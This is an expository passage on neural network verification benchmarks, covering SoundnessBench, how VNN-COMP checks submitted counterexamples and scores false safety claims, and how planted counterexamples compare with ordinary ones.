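The sampling methods did better than SuperSimple's PGD on networks with five inputs but much worse on networks with thousands. NNV's samples, rather than its exact analysis, probably found all 47 collision-avoidance counterexamples, because NNV took 7 to 8 seconds on every unsafe instance and more than 17 on every safe one that it solved. PGD's poor result on these instances may come from too few restarts, since α,β-CROWN found all 47 counterexamples in about half a second each.

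The numbers also depend on how benchmark designers chose the instances. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes every image on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 restarts. A benchmark on power networks uses input ranges that its designers adjusted until a simple PGD attack failed. SuperSimple found no counterexamples on that benchmark, while three verifiers each found six.

The SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers, but its networks aren't trained. Its designer generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. An input is a counterexample exactly when its values are all 0 or 1 and satisfy the formula. Eight verifiers found all 50 counterexamples, while SuperSimple found 34 and gave 14 wrong answers. So the difficulty of SoundnessBench comes from its training, not from having answers known in advance.

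### Checking a reported counterexample

If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it by submitting the input. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that some verifiers left out the corresponding outputs or submitted ones that didn't match the network's. The organisers therefore ignored the submitted outputs and ran the network on each input themselves.

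Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance can make a safe instance unsafe, because it slightly enlarges the input box. One verifier could then prove the original property while another submitted a counterexample from just outside the box, and both would count as correct.

The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on this input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and classify the result as follows.

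- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any verifier that called the instance safe loses 150 points.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but the result cannot be used against a verifier that called the instance safe.
- Otherwise, the answer is wrong.

The second rule allows for rounding. Two programs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different outputs, which matters when f is very close to 0. The rule also lets contradictory answers both earn points. If f* is 0.00005, one verifier can prove the instance safe and another can submit the minimiser, and each gets 10 points. Larger errors fail the check. In the earlier example, where f is 0.02 everywhere but E-Globe's solver could report −0.012, a verifier that submitted that input would lose 150 points. The planted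 inputs in the original SoundnessBench should pass easily, because training pushes f towards −0.01, a hundred times the tolerance.

Agate's results show that a mistake at this stage can cause many wrong answers. It gave 955, 661 of them on safeNLP, and its developer reports that an error in the last processing step made its counterexamples invalid. The search itself may have worked well.

False claims of safety are harder to catch. The organisers penalise such a claim only when another verifier submits a valid counterexample, even if the benchmark's designer already knows the answer. Ladner and colleagues plan to consider using these known answers in future competitions.

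On the vision-transformer benchmark in 2026, ACT claimed to prove all 200 instances safe, while the next best verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's vision-transformer result may be correct, but Marabou's false claims in 2023 followed the same pattern on the same benchmark. The scoring cannot distinguish a correct claim of safety from a false one when no counterexample is known.

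### How far planted counterexamples resemble ordinary ones

Strong attacks miss some counterexamples in ordinary networks, but these seem to be rare. In the BaB-Attack experiments, they made up less than 1% of the known counterexamples, although there may be more among the undecided images.

SoundnessBench consists almost entirely of this rare kind, and its networks are trained under unusual conditions. In the original version, a single layer of the simplest convolutional network has 100,000 weights, but the network has to fit only 20 random points and the planted inputs, so it has ample capacity to form a narrow dip around each planted input. Training on thousands of real images does not push a classifier in a comparable way to be wrong at one chosen input and right everywhere around it.

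Training against attacks could produce hidden counterexamples by accident, because it removes the ones that PGD finds and may leave others. The experiments with fewer stored attack points give some evidence that this is uncommon. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on the latest attack points, as ordinary adversarial training does, all their attempts to hide counterexamples failed. But they tested this on one small architecture, so the result is weak evidence about large image classifiers.

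The benchmark is therefore useful for testing what a verifier can do after PGD has failed, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often PGD fails. SuperSimple found none of the planted counterexamples, but it found 85% of the counterexamples in the whole main track.
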